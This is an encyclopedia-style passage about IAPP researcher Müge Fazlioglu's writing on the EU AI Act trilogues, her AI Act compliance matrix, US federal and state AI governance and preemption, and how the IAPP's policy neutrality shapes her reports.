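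*Contentious areas in the EU AI Act trilogues* dates from 2023, when the European Parliament, the member states and the Commission were negotiating the Act in three-way talks called trilogues. The Act bans a few uses of AI and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants. Parliament wanted to ban live facial recognition in public places, while governments wanted exceptions for the police. France, Germany and Italy also resisted binding rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT. The final Act, in force since August 2024, lets police use live facial recognition for a short list of serious purposes. It also regulates general-purpose models and places extra duties on the most powerful.

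Fazlioglu's EU AI Act Compliance Matrix is a reference tool for companies that must comply with the act. A matrix suits this law because a company's duties depend on both the system's risk and the company's role. For example, the developer of a program that ranks job applicants has more duties than an employer that uses it. The IAPP still featured the matrix among its resources in November 2026.

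American policy has changed more since she wrote about it. Her overview *US federal AI governance* dates from around the time of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. In *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan report that Trump issued a largely deregulatory order late in 2025, which also set up a Justice Department task force to target state AI laws.

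Preemption is now disputed in AI law as well. In 2025 a House committee proposed a moratorium on enforcing state AI rules, but Congress dropped the moratorium after a long Senate debate. A bipartisan House proposal of June 2026 would preempt state AI laws for three years (Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

Fazlioglu is credited on the IAPP's federal privacy tracker and its overview of comprehensive state privacy laws. Her colleagues wrote the IAPP's analyses of state AI bills. Richard Sentinella and Cobun Zweifel-Keegan wrote the 2025 analysis, and David Botero and Zweifel-Keegan wrote the 2026 one. Both accompany a tracker of AI bills that apply across industries. The tracker treats voluntary and mandatory requirements the same, so readers can't tell from it alone how strict a bill is.

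### Policy neutrality and official citations

The IAPP's policy neutrality limits how much of her own views Fazlioglu's reports show. In her tracker, for instance, she notes that a bill preserves state law but doesn't say whether she thinks it should. Her suggestion that both parties give up their favoured clauses is a judgement about what could pass, and doesn't show which clause she would rather keep.

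She expresses her views more freely in signed articles. In her analysis of the ADPPA, she quoted with approval the legal scholar Chris Hoofnagle's claim that big companies' support for privacy regulation hides a "radically deregulatory agenda". In *Most consumers want data privacy and will act to defend it*, which the IAPP labels as opinion, she calls for companies and governments to put privacy at the centre of their relationships with people.

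Fazlioglu's comparison of COPRA and CDPA shows the IAPP's own interest in new privacy laws, though this does not make the comparison less accurate. CDPA would have let the FTC approve certification programmes run by associations, and she openly named the IAPP as an example. She also predicted that a federal law would expand the responsibilities of privacy professionals more than the GDPR had.

According to her IAPP profile, her work has been cited by the European Parliament, the United Nations and the Congressional Research Service, which prepares research for members of Congress. The profile doesn't name the citing documents, so the claim rests on the IAPP's word. The claim is plausible because officials can use her comparisons and trackers to see what a bill contains or how many bills there are, even if they disagree with her conclusions.
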